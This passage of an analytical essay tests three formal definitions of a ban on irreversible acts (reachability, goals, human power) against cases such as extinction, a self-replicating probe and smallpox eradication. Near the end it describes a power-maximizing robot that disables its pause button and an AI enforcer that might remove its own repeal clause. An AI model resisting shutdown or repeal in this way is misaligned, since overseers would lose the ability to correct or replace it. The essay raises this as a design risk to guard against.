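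Courts have had to apply this phrase to oil and gas leases. The government first leases the land, and the company applies for permission to drill later, so the lease by itself doesn't disturb the land. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the government had leased forest land in Wyoming without preparing an environmental impact statement. Some of the leases let the government set conditions on drilling but not refuse it. The court held that issuing those leases was itself the irreversible commitment. As the National Academies explain, the government could put off the review only if the lease reserved complete power to prevent any disturbance of the surface.

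Environmental Law Reporter's *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* summarizes a later case about 19 leases in a part of Montana that the Forest Service had rated highly as wilderness. The court followed its decision in *Conner v. Burford* and held that leases forbidding any use of the surface without specific government approval were not irreversible commitments, but that the other leases needed an impact statement first.

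The courts were in effect asking about reachability. An undrilled forest remains reachable as long as somebody has the power to refuse drilling. This test identifies the decisive act before any physical damage occurs, and nobody has to count states or choose a discount factor. A ban based on it could cover launching a probe that nobody can recall, or passing a law that gives an AI system powers no later government can take back.

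But the environmental law requires only a study, and an agency that has examined the consequences may make the commitment anyway. A ban based on the same test would be much stricter. Judges in these cases also look at legal power, which may be worth little in practice. For example, a constitution could let citizens dismiss an AI enforcer that controls every police robot, but they might be unable to make it give up control. The test also doesn't cover losses that involve no commitment, as when families gradually stop speaking a language.

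### Using a score to check the list

People who must obey a list of acts and commitments can read it and know beforehand whether a project is legal, and they can argue about one entry without reopening the rest. But the list still misses whatever its drafters didn't think of.

Scores could help find acts that the list has missed. The enforcer would apply the list, while a separate body scored acts that weren't on it. People would review any act with a high score and could add it to the list. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI agent could treat a large penalty as a signal to ask its designer instead of a reason to stop. A low score for a listed act would be a weak reason to reconsider that entry, since the description might leave out whatever the act destroys.

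Waghmare and Sufi carried out a small audit of this type. They compared their labels with the hints that toolmakers had supplied for 481 of the tools, and the two disagreed on 118. For 61 of these, the disagreement affected whether an agent would have to ask permission. Only the labels would have required permission for 20 tools, and only the hints would have required it for the other 41. Either source could be wrong, but the comparison narrowed the 481 tools to 61 worth checking.

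Mistakes in the score would do less harm if it only triggered a review. An error in a score that determined what is legal could permit a catastrophe or forbid a vaccine, but a review triggered by too high a score would only cause some delay. The act would have to wait during the review, as federal projects wait for an impact statement, and the reviewers would have to set the trigger high enough to keep up with the cases.

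The same body could add up the small losses from all the acts that the list permits. If a decade's total was too high, it could propose a limit on whichever activity had contributed most, without issuing tradable permits for those losses. It would need explicit authority to amend the list.

An audit can't reveal anything missing from both the list and the description behind the score. If the same people write both, they will probably leave out the same things, so the drafters should give the two jobs to different groups.

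## Testing the definition on hard cases and on the ban itself

A fully specified ban needs a measure, a description of the world, a baseline, a decision about whose abilities count and a threshold. Testing them together on the same cases shows which choice causes the ban to forbid something harmless or permit a disaster. The three rules below are invented examples, and another drafter could reasonably choose different numbers.

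### Three complete definitions

The society with ten features now has 8 billion people and a full list of those features. Six need people: free elections, freedom to publish, freedom of movement, working hospitals, reliable harvests and the minority language. The other four could outlast people: a stable climate, the wild plant, unclaimed stars and the smallpox virus. A biologist persuaded the drafters to include the virus because laboratories keep samples for research.

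All three rules use the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, and the enforcer assumes that everyone except the actor carries on as usual.

- The reachability rule treats humanity as a single agent, and the machines that enforce laws as part of its surroundings. It forbids any act that lowers the average reachability of the 1,024 states by 0.25 or more, with a discount factor of 0.99 a year. Gains don't count.
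- The goals rule also treats humanity as a single agent. Nine goals are to have a particular feature intact 500 years after the act. The tenth is that nobody is catching smallpox by then, since few people want to keep the virus for its own sake. The enforcer estimates humanity's best chance of achieving each goal, and the rule forbids any act that changes these chances by an average of 0.05 or more, up or down.
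- The power rule uses the human power metric. Each person has ten bits of power from personal choices, such as where to live and what to study. There are 8 billion places, and an empty one counts as a person with no choices. The rule forbids any act that lowers long-term power by half a bit or more, with both discount factors at 0.99 a year and ξ, η and ρ all set to 1.

Each threshold is half the score for permanently losing one feature, one goal or one bit per person.

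*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a different baseline for limiting what an AI system may do. It would permit an action if people can expect to be no more powerless in the long run than if today's level of power lasted forever. That would be too lenient in a society that was making progress. If new medicines were about to give everyone one more bit of power, this baseline would allow an act that took one bit from everyone, because people would end up with no less power than they have today. The power rule would forbid the act, because it compares doing the act with not doing it.

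### Six cases

The probe in the table builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, and nobody can recall it. It travels at a tenth of the speed of light and reaches the nearest star in about 42 years. The discovery is an unexpected cure for a wheat blight, which raises the best achievable chance of reliable harvests 500 years from now from 30 to 90 per cent. In the smallpox case, someone destroys the last samples of the virus when nobody could recreate it. The constitution guarantees free elections forever, and an AI enforces it so well that nobody can amend it.

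| Case | Intended verdict | Reachability rule | Goals rule | Power rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Forbid | Forbid (0.999) | Forbid (0.6) | Forbid (10 bits) |
| Launching the probe | Forbid | Forbid (0.33) | Forbid (0.1) | Allow (0), wrong |
| Publishing the cure | Allow | Allow (0) | Forbid (0.06), wrong | Allow (a gain) |
| Eradicating smallpox | Allow | Forbid (0.5), wrong | Allow (0) | Allow (about 0) |
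| Birth of a child | Allow | Allow (0) | Allow (0) | Allow (0) |
| Permanent constitution | Forbid | Forbid (0.5) | Allow (0), wrong | Allow (0 or a gain), wrong |

The intended verdicts come from the purpose of the long reflection. Extinction would end the reflection, and MacAskill's list includes space settlement and AGI-enforced institutions. The other three acts are ordinary life, new knowledge, and a change that almost everyone confidently considers good.

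### A one-in-five chance of extinction

All three rules forbid acts that are certain to cause extinction, but real proposals would carry only a risk of it. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The reachability rule scores it at about 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the experiment is legal. The rule allows any risk of extinction below 25 per cent if the act does no other damage.

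The limit under the goals rule is about 8 per cent. It would be lower, but extinction leaves four of the ten goals achieved: the climate is stable, the wild plant survives, nobody has claimed the stars and nobody catches smallpox. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, ending the episode made every auxiliary goal unachievable, but a list that people write can easily include goals that an empty world would satisfy.

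The power rule is far stricter and forbids any risk of extinction above about 1 in 2,500. It averages people's powerlessness before taking the logarithm. Extinction would make each of the 8 billion places about a thousand times as powerless, so even a small chance of it raises the average substantially.

With a threshold of 0.0004, the reachability rule could be almost as strict, but it would then forbid any act that suspended one feature for a month, such as postponing an election because of a flood. A separate limit on the probability of extinction would work better, though the drafters would have to name extinction instead of relying on the measure to cover it.

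### A slower probe

The reachability rule forbids the probe only because the probe is fast. The stars stay unclaimed until it arrives, so the loss begins 42 years after launch, and this delay lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.33. At a twentieth of the speed of light, the probe would take about 85 years and score 0.21, so the rule would allow it. The rule allows any act that destroys a single feature if the loss begins more than 69 years after the act.

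Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 a year would prohibit the slower probe, but it would also make lasting but reversible losses count as trivial. A tyranny could legally abolish elections as long as people could restore them within about 6,900 years. The goals rule has a similar gap because its 500-year deadline permits a probe that arrives in year 501.

The drafters could instead add a feature that records whether a probe that can't be recalled is on its way. The loss would then begin at launch, whatever the probe's speed. American environmental law uses the same idea in its point of commitment, and the definition would still handle the other cases correctly. But the feature works only for kinds of commitment that someone has thought to list.

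The power rule does not flag the probe's launch, however fast the probe travels, because no individual decides what happens to the stars and so the launch takes away nobody's personal choices. The metric did not flag the end of free elections for the same reason.

### Smallpox and the constitution

The reachability rule forbids eradicating smallpox because it counts all states equally. Giving little weight to the states with the virus would correct this. But people who value free elections would presumably also give little weight to the states without them. If those states had 10 per cent of the total weight, the permanent constitution would score only 0.1 and become legal.

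The goals rule correctly permits the eradication of smallpox, but it wrongly permits a constitution that guarantees elections forever. Its list includes the goal of keeping elections but no goal that would require ending or replacing them, so the constitution doesn't make any listed goal harder to achieve. The drafters could list two goals for each feature, one for keeping it and one for ending it. With twenty goals and the threshold halved to match, the rule would forbid the constitution. It would also forbid the eradication of smallpox, because keeping the virus would now be a goal.

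The power rule may even count the constitution as a benefit, because an AI that will enforce elections forever is predictable. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot maximizing human power generally does best to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, since a person who knows what the robot will do can plan around it. The proof covers only a single, perfectly rational person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* rewards commitments more directly, by assuming that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because they thought it realistic.

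Measuring the power of groups instead would correct the results for both the probe and the constitution. Humanity as a whole can settle all ten questions, and each of these acts would leave it unable to settle one of them. But destroying the smallpox virus would do the same, so the rule would forbid that too.

All three measures fail to distinguish eradicating smallpox from guaranteeing elections. Both acts permanently rule out something that most people now consider bad, so a measure that excludes today's opinions forbids both, and one based on those opinions allows both. To separate the two, the drafters would have to decide which of today's convictions later generations might have good reason to reject. Most people would be happy to rule out smallpox forever. Guaranteeing elections forever is a harder case, because a wiser society might find a better way to govern itself.

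### Publishing a cure or a virus

The goals rule forbids the wheat cure because it counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, it would allow the cure, and the other five verdicts would stay the same. Counting gains matters less here than for a robot that might avoid being switched off, because the goals rule measures humanity's abilities rather than the actor's. If a faction seized power, the rule would normally count a loss for everyone else, provided the list included a goal that the faction had blocked.

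Some discoveries are dangerous to publish. *The precipice* (2023), a reader's blog post about Ord's book, repeats Ord's advice against unilateral irreversible actions, with radical geoengineering and publishing the smallpox genome as examples. Nobody can undo the genome's publication, but the reachability rule scores it at zero unless the enforcer predicts an attack, because publication makes no listed state harder to reach.

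Publishing the smallpox sequence lowers the score for eradication. If a laboratory could rebuild the virus from the sequence in a year, destroying the last samples would score only 0.005. A government could therefore get around the rule by publishing instructions for making smallpox and then destroying its samples. Scientists did publish the sequence in the 1990s, so destroying the remaining samples would no longer put the virus permanently out of reach.

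The drafters could treat every disclosure as a loss of secrecy, but that would forbid publishing the wheat cure too. They could instead add a feature for whether the world is secure against smallpox, since publication might permanently end that security. The rule would then cover publishing this sequence, but not publishing instructions for a weapon nobody had thought of.

### Births and empty places

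All three rules allow the birth of a child, but small changes to them would forbid it. If the description of the world recorded every person, each birth would be irreversible, because the world could not return to a state in which that child had never existed. The power rule allows births because it counts a newborn with no choices the same as the empty place the newborn fills, and the score improves as the child grows up.

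The difficulty is with births that don't happen. Suppose a new contraceptive leads to about four million fewer births, and no other people ever take those children's place. If the children would have had no choices before age 18 and ten bits of power afterwards, long-term power falls by half a bit, and the rule forbids the contraceptive unless the extra choices it gives people make up for the loss.

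Counting only living people would make the contraceptive legal. But it would forbid a child benefit that led to twenty million extra births, and it would again give an empty world the highest score.

### Applying the ban to itself

A ban on irreversible acts is itself an act, so its own definition should apply to it. Suppose the society permanently forbids the loss of any of its ten features, and the enforcer never fails. Only the state with all ten intact is then reachable, so the ban has put the other 1,023 of the 1,024 states out of reach. Its undiscounted score is 0.999, compared with 0.5 for any single act that it forbids.

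By the reachability rule, the permanent ban is worse than any one of the losses it prevents. It gets the same score as extinction because both leave only one reachable state. The rule doesn't account for the difference between a thriving society and an empty planet.

Supporters of the ban could reply that society would be worse off without it. If the society would otherwise quickly lose three features, the baseline reaches only 128 states. The ban puts all 128 out of reach, but its score falls to 0.125, which is low enough to be legal. This comparison is reasonable, because avoiding catastrophe is the usual argument for a ban. It also gives anyone who wants permanent control a reason to predict disaster without that control.

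The ability to repeal the ban changes the result. If repeal takes 20 years, every other state is still reachable after that delay, and the ban scores about 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.99 a year. The reachability rule would therefore allow the ban, as it would any delay of up to about 28 years. A ban that nobody could repeal and that expired after 10,000 years would score almost 1, so the rule would not allow it.

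The goals rule gives the permanent ban a score of zero, because none of its ten goals requires losing a feature. If someone adds the goal of settling other stars, the ban makes one of eleven goals impossible and scores 0.09, so the rule forbids it. If the ban were repealed after 20 years, humanity would still have 480 years to reach a star, and the score would return to zero. Whether the rule forbids a permanent ban depends on whether any listed goal requires a loss. Settlement is an obvious goal to include, since the long reflection is supposed to leave that choice open.

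Under the power rule, the ban would mostly not count as a loss of power, because individuals couldn't end elections or ruin the climate by themselves. It would count as a loss if it also took away a personal choice, such as the deep self-modification on MacAskill's list. If everyone permanently lost one bit of power, the ban would break the rule.

### Hard to overturn, but not impossible

These results quantify a paradox in the long reflection, which is that keeping humanity's options open may require powerful institutions that close some of them. The reference entry *Long reflection* describes trade-offs between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open as pervasive and inescapable. It adds that these trade-offs may undermine the idea of separate stages, with security first and reflection second.

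Ord discusses the same tension in *The Precipice* and thinks delays or large supermajorities would probably be better than a strict prohibition on lock-in, though he finds the idea of locking in only the minimizing of lock-in elegant. Like many constitutions, even the commitment to avoid existential catastrophe could be very difficult to overturn but not impossible, so that people could still change it in the unlikely event that they later find good reason to.

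Only one of Ord's two safeguards raises the ban's score under the reachability rule. A 20-year delay raises it to 0.18, but a supermajority requirement adds nothing, because the measure assumes that humanity acts as one agent under its best policy. Even a ban that needed the consent of all 8 billion people would score almost zero if the vote took one day.

The rule also leaves out the harm and effort that repeal would involve. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for other burdens, and suggests adding a term for them. Without that term, a ban that people could overturn only through a 20-year war would score the same as one they could repeal after 20 years of debate.

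An enforcer could use the predicted chance of repeal instead of the best policy. Suppose the society votes every 20 years, and each vote has a 5 per cent chance of ending the ban. The score is then 0.82, far above the threshold. The rule would allow the ban only if each vote had at least a two-in-three chance of ending it, and such a ban would probably end at the first vote.

A ban meant to last through the long reflection would do even worse. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 500 such votes in 10,000 years, it could face no more than a 1-in-4,700 chance of repeal at each. It would then score 0.998, almost the same as a permanent ban.

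These predictions would be hard to make. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* argues that constitutions become harder to amend, and change less often, when more institutions can veto an amendment and when each needs a larger majority. It also reports that many researchers attribute the frequency of amendment to culture instead. If they are right, the enforcer couldn't predict the chance of repeal from the text of the ban.

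A better test would measure how likely people would be to succeed if they came to want repeal, as the human power metric does for other goals. A ban that lasted 10,000 years because most people kept supporting it could then still count as reversible. The test would fail if someone had designed a population that could never want repeal.

### What a repealable ban would protect

A ban with a 20-year delay would stop a single company from launching a probe, and it would stop a government that had a majority for only a few years, but it would not stop a majority willing to wait. In MacAskill's example, a government uses ten years of secure power to obtain twenty more, and a faction could stay in power the same way until the delay ended. The main argument for the long reflection is that past majorities were confidently wrong for centuries, so 20 years of steady support is weak evidence that a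 majority is right.

A repeal can be reversed until somebody acts on it. If the ban ended on Monday and a probe left on Tuesday, reinstating the ban on Wednesday wouldn't bring the probe back. The drafters could require a second vote before each act the ban had covered, so that the repeal didn't permit every launch at once.

Twenty years could also be too long. If the ban wrongly blocked the wheat cure, people would starve before they could repeal it. A faster procedure for exempting individual acts would help, but anyone who wanted to launch a probe would then have a reason to call the launch urgent.

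The enforcer might also work against repeal. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a robot with a pause button, a very patient robot leaves the button working if the chance of a pause at each step, multiplied by the number of bits its help adds to the person's power, is less than about 1. This approximation assumes that the person has plenty of power with or without the robot's help. If its help adds 20 bits and the chance of a pause is 10 per cent, the product is 2 and the robot disables the button. An enforcer built to maximize human power might remove the repeal clause for the same reason, so repeal must not depend on its consent.

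A permanent ban could apply to a much smaller set of outcomes. If the drafters add extinction to the description as one extra state, permanently banning only extinction removes one of 1,025 states and scores about 0.001, so even the reachability rule allows it. A repealable ban could cover everything else. This matches Ord's view that locking in a few constraints can reduce lock-in overall.

A narrow ban would also answer part of Hanson's objection. In the essay excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson says preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics, would take far weaker and less intrusive coordination. A permanent ban limited to those dangers could leave languages, laws and customs alone.

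The narrow ban's low score reflects only what the ban forbids. An enforcer strong enough to prevent every extinction might also be strong enough to end elections, and a permanent one would keep that power after its makers died. To account for this, the state description would need a feature for whether people can still replace the enforcer. If they can't, half the states become unreachable and the narrow ban scores about 0.5, the same as the permanent constitution.
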